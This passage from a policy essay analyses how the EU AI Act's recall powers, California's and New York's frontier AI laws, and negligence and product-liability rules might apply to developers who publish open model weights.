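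Some of these duties apply differently once the weights are public. A developer has no reason to guard a file against theft when anyone can download it, so the security commitments in the EU's voluntary code of practice end at publication. Developers can report only the incidents they learn about, and developers of open models often learn about them from outsiders. Evaluation before release therefore has to provide most of the protection.

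### What recall could mean for a downloaded file

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. These are requests, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue last year was above $200 billion, so its maximum fine would be more than $6 billion.

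Restricting a model works best before publication, when the developer still has the only copy. Withdrawing a model would mean taking the files down and asking sites such as Hugging Face to do the same. The withdrawals of WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggest that this would inconvenience casual users but leave everyone else's copies working.

Recall is harder to interpret. The Act defines it for AI systems, meaning products built on models, as any measure "aiming to achieve" their return or taking them out of use. It does not define the recall of a model separately. If the Commission applies the same definition, a developer could comply by making a serious attempt. It might:

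- ask companies that host the model for customers to switch it off;
- write to everyone who gave contact details when downloading it;
- end the licences of those who keep using it, if the licence allows this;
- offer a safer replacement and explain why people should change.

This resembles a car recall. The manufacturer writes to owners and pays for the repair, and people still consider the car recalled even though many owners never bring theirs in. But people can copy model weights for others, which they can't do with an unrepaired car.

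The other reading is that recall means getting the copies back. That is impossible, and the Commission may request only measures that are "necessary and appropriate", so I think the first reading is much more likely. Under that reading, even recall, the strongest measure in the article, gives the Commission little power over a model already in circulation. It would be most useful against companies that run the model as a service, since they have offices and customers, and least useful against anyone who keeps a copy at home.

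A dialogue between a regulator and a company takes weeks at best, so the Commission would do better to make its request before the developer publishes the weights, for instance while the model is available only as a hosted service.

### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe their assessments of those risks when they release a model. They must report certain serious incidents to the state and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state could therefore bring a case something like the FTC's against Facebook without needing an earlier order against the developer. But the maximum penalty is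 $1 million per violation, and Meta's revenue exceeds that every three minutes.

The law treats publishing weights as one way of deploying a model and requires the same disclosures as for a hosted launch. Large developers must explain how they secure their *unreleased* weights, so the company still decides whether to release them. Developers must report the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, a test the LLaMA leak of 2023 would not have met. The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out information that people could get in similar form without an AI model, which is a version of the marginal-risk argument.

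An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely. After open-source developers objected that they could not shut down other people's copies, legislators limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule could have stopped a release of weights on the ground that it was irreversible. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

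### Who should answer for misuse

The people who misused Facebook's data paid very little. Kogan and Nix settled with the FTC without paying a fine. An SCL company paid £15,000 for ignoring an ICO order to give an American academic the data it held about him. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt, so almost all the money came from Facebook. Anyone hurt by a criminal using a downloaded model would also have reason to sue the developer, because it is easy to find and can pay.

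The case for holding the developer responsible is that it made the last decision anyone could control. It chose to publish the weights instead of hosting the model, knowing that some strangers would misuse them and that it could not stop this. Under American negligence law, someone else's crime does not always excuse carelessness. A hotel that leaves its master keys on the front desk, for example, can hardly claim that a theft using them was unforeseeable. Law professor Gabriel Weil went further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that courts should treat developing and deploying the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, so that developers would pay for harm even if they had been careful.

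The opposing view is that responsibility lies with the person who chose to commit the crime. Most people who download a model do nothing wrong with it, and sellers of kitchen knives do not compensate stabbing victims. The US Supreme Court has been reluctant to hold suppliers of widely used products liable for their customers' crimes. In 2023 it rejected a claim that Twitter had aided a terrorist attack by letting Islamic State use its service, and in 2025 it rejected Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided cartels. Both cases concerned aiding a crime, which is harder to prove than negligence, so they do not settle whether a supplier could be liable for negligence. Defenders of open models also worry that universities could not bear the risk of liability, leaving only large companies with hosted models.

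I find the negligence argument more convincing than either extreme. A developer can't correct a mistake after publishing weights, so it is reasonable to expect more testing than before the launch of a hosted model. A developer that did this testing and made a sensible judgement shouldn't be liable for every crime that follows, but one that published without checking the risks has done roughly what the ICO fined Facebook for.

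A separate EU law on defective products will cover software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims will not have to prove carelessness, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability just because a third party contributed to the damage. But a person who substantially alters a product can become its manufacturer, and this might apply to someone who strips out a model's safeguards. Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, though it is unclear whether Meta's releases would qualify. The law also does not compensate purely financial losses or invasions of privacy by themselves, so it would probably not help a defrauded pensioner and would not have helped Ben.

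Proof would be a problem under any of these rules, since a victim can seldom identify which model was used. Even if she could, the developer would argue that its release had added little to the danger. That argument gets stronger as more comparable models become available to download, so developers who publish a dangerous capability first have the most to fear from a lawsuit.
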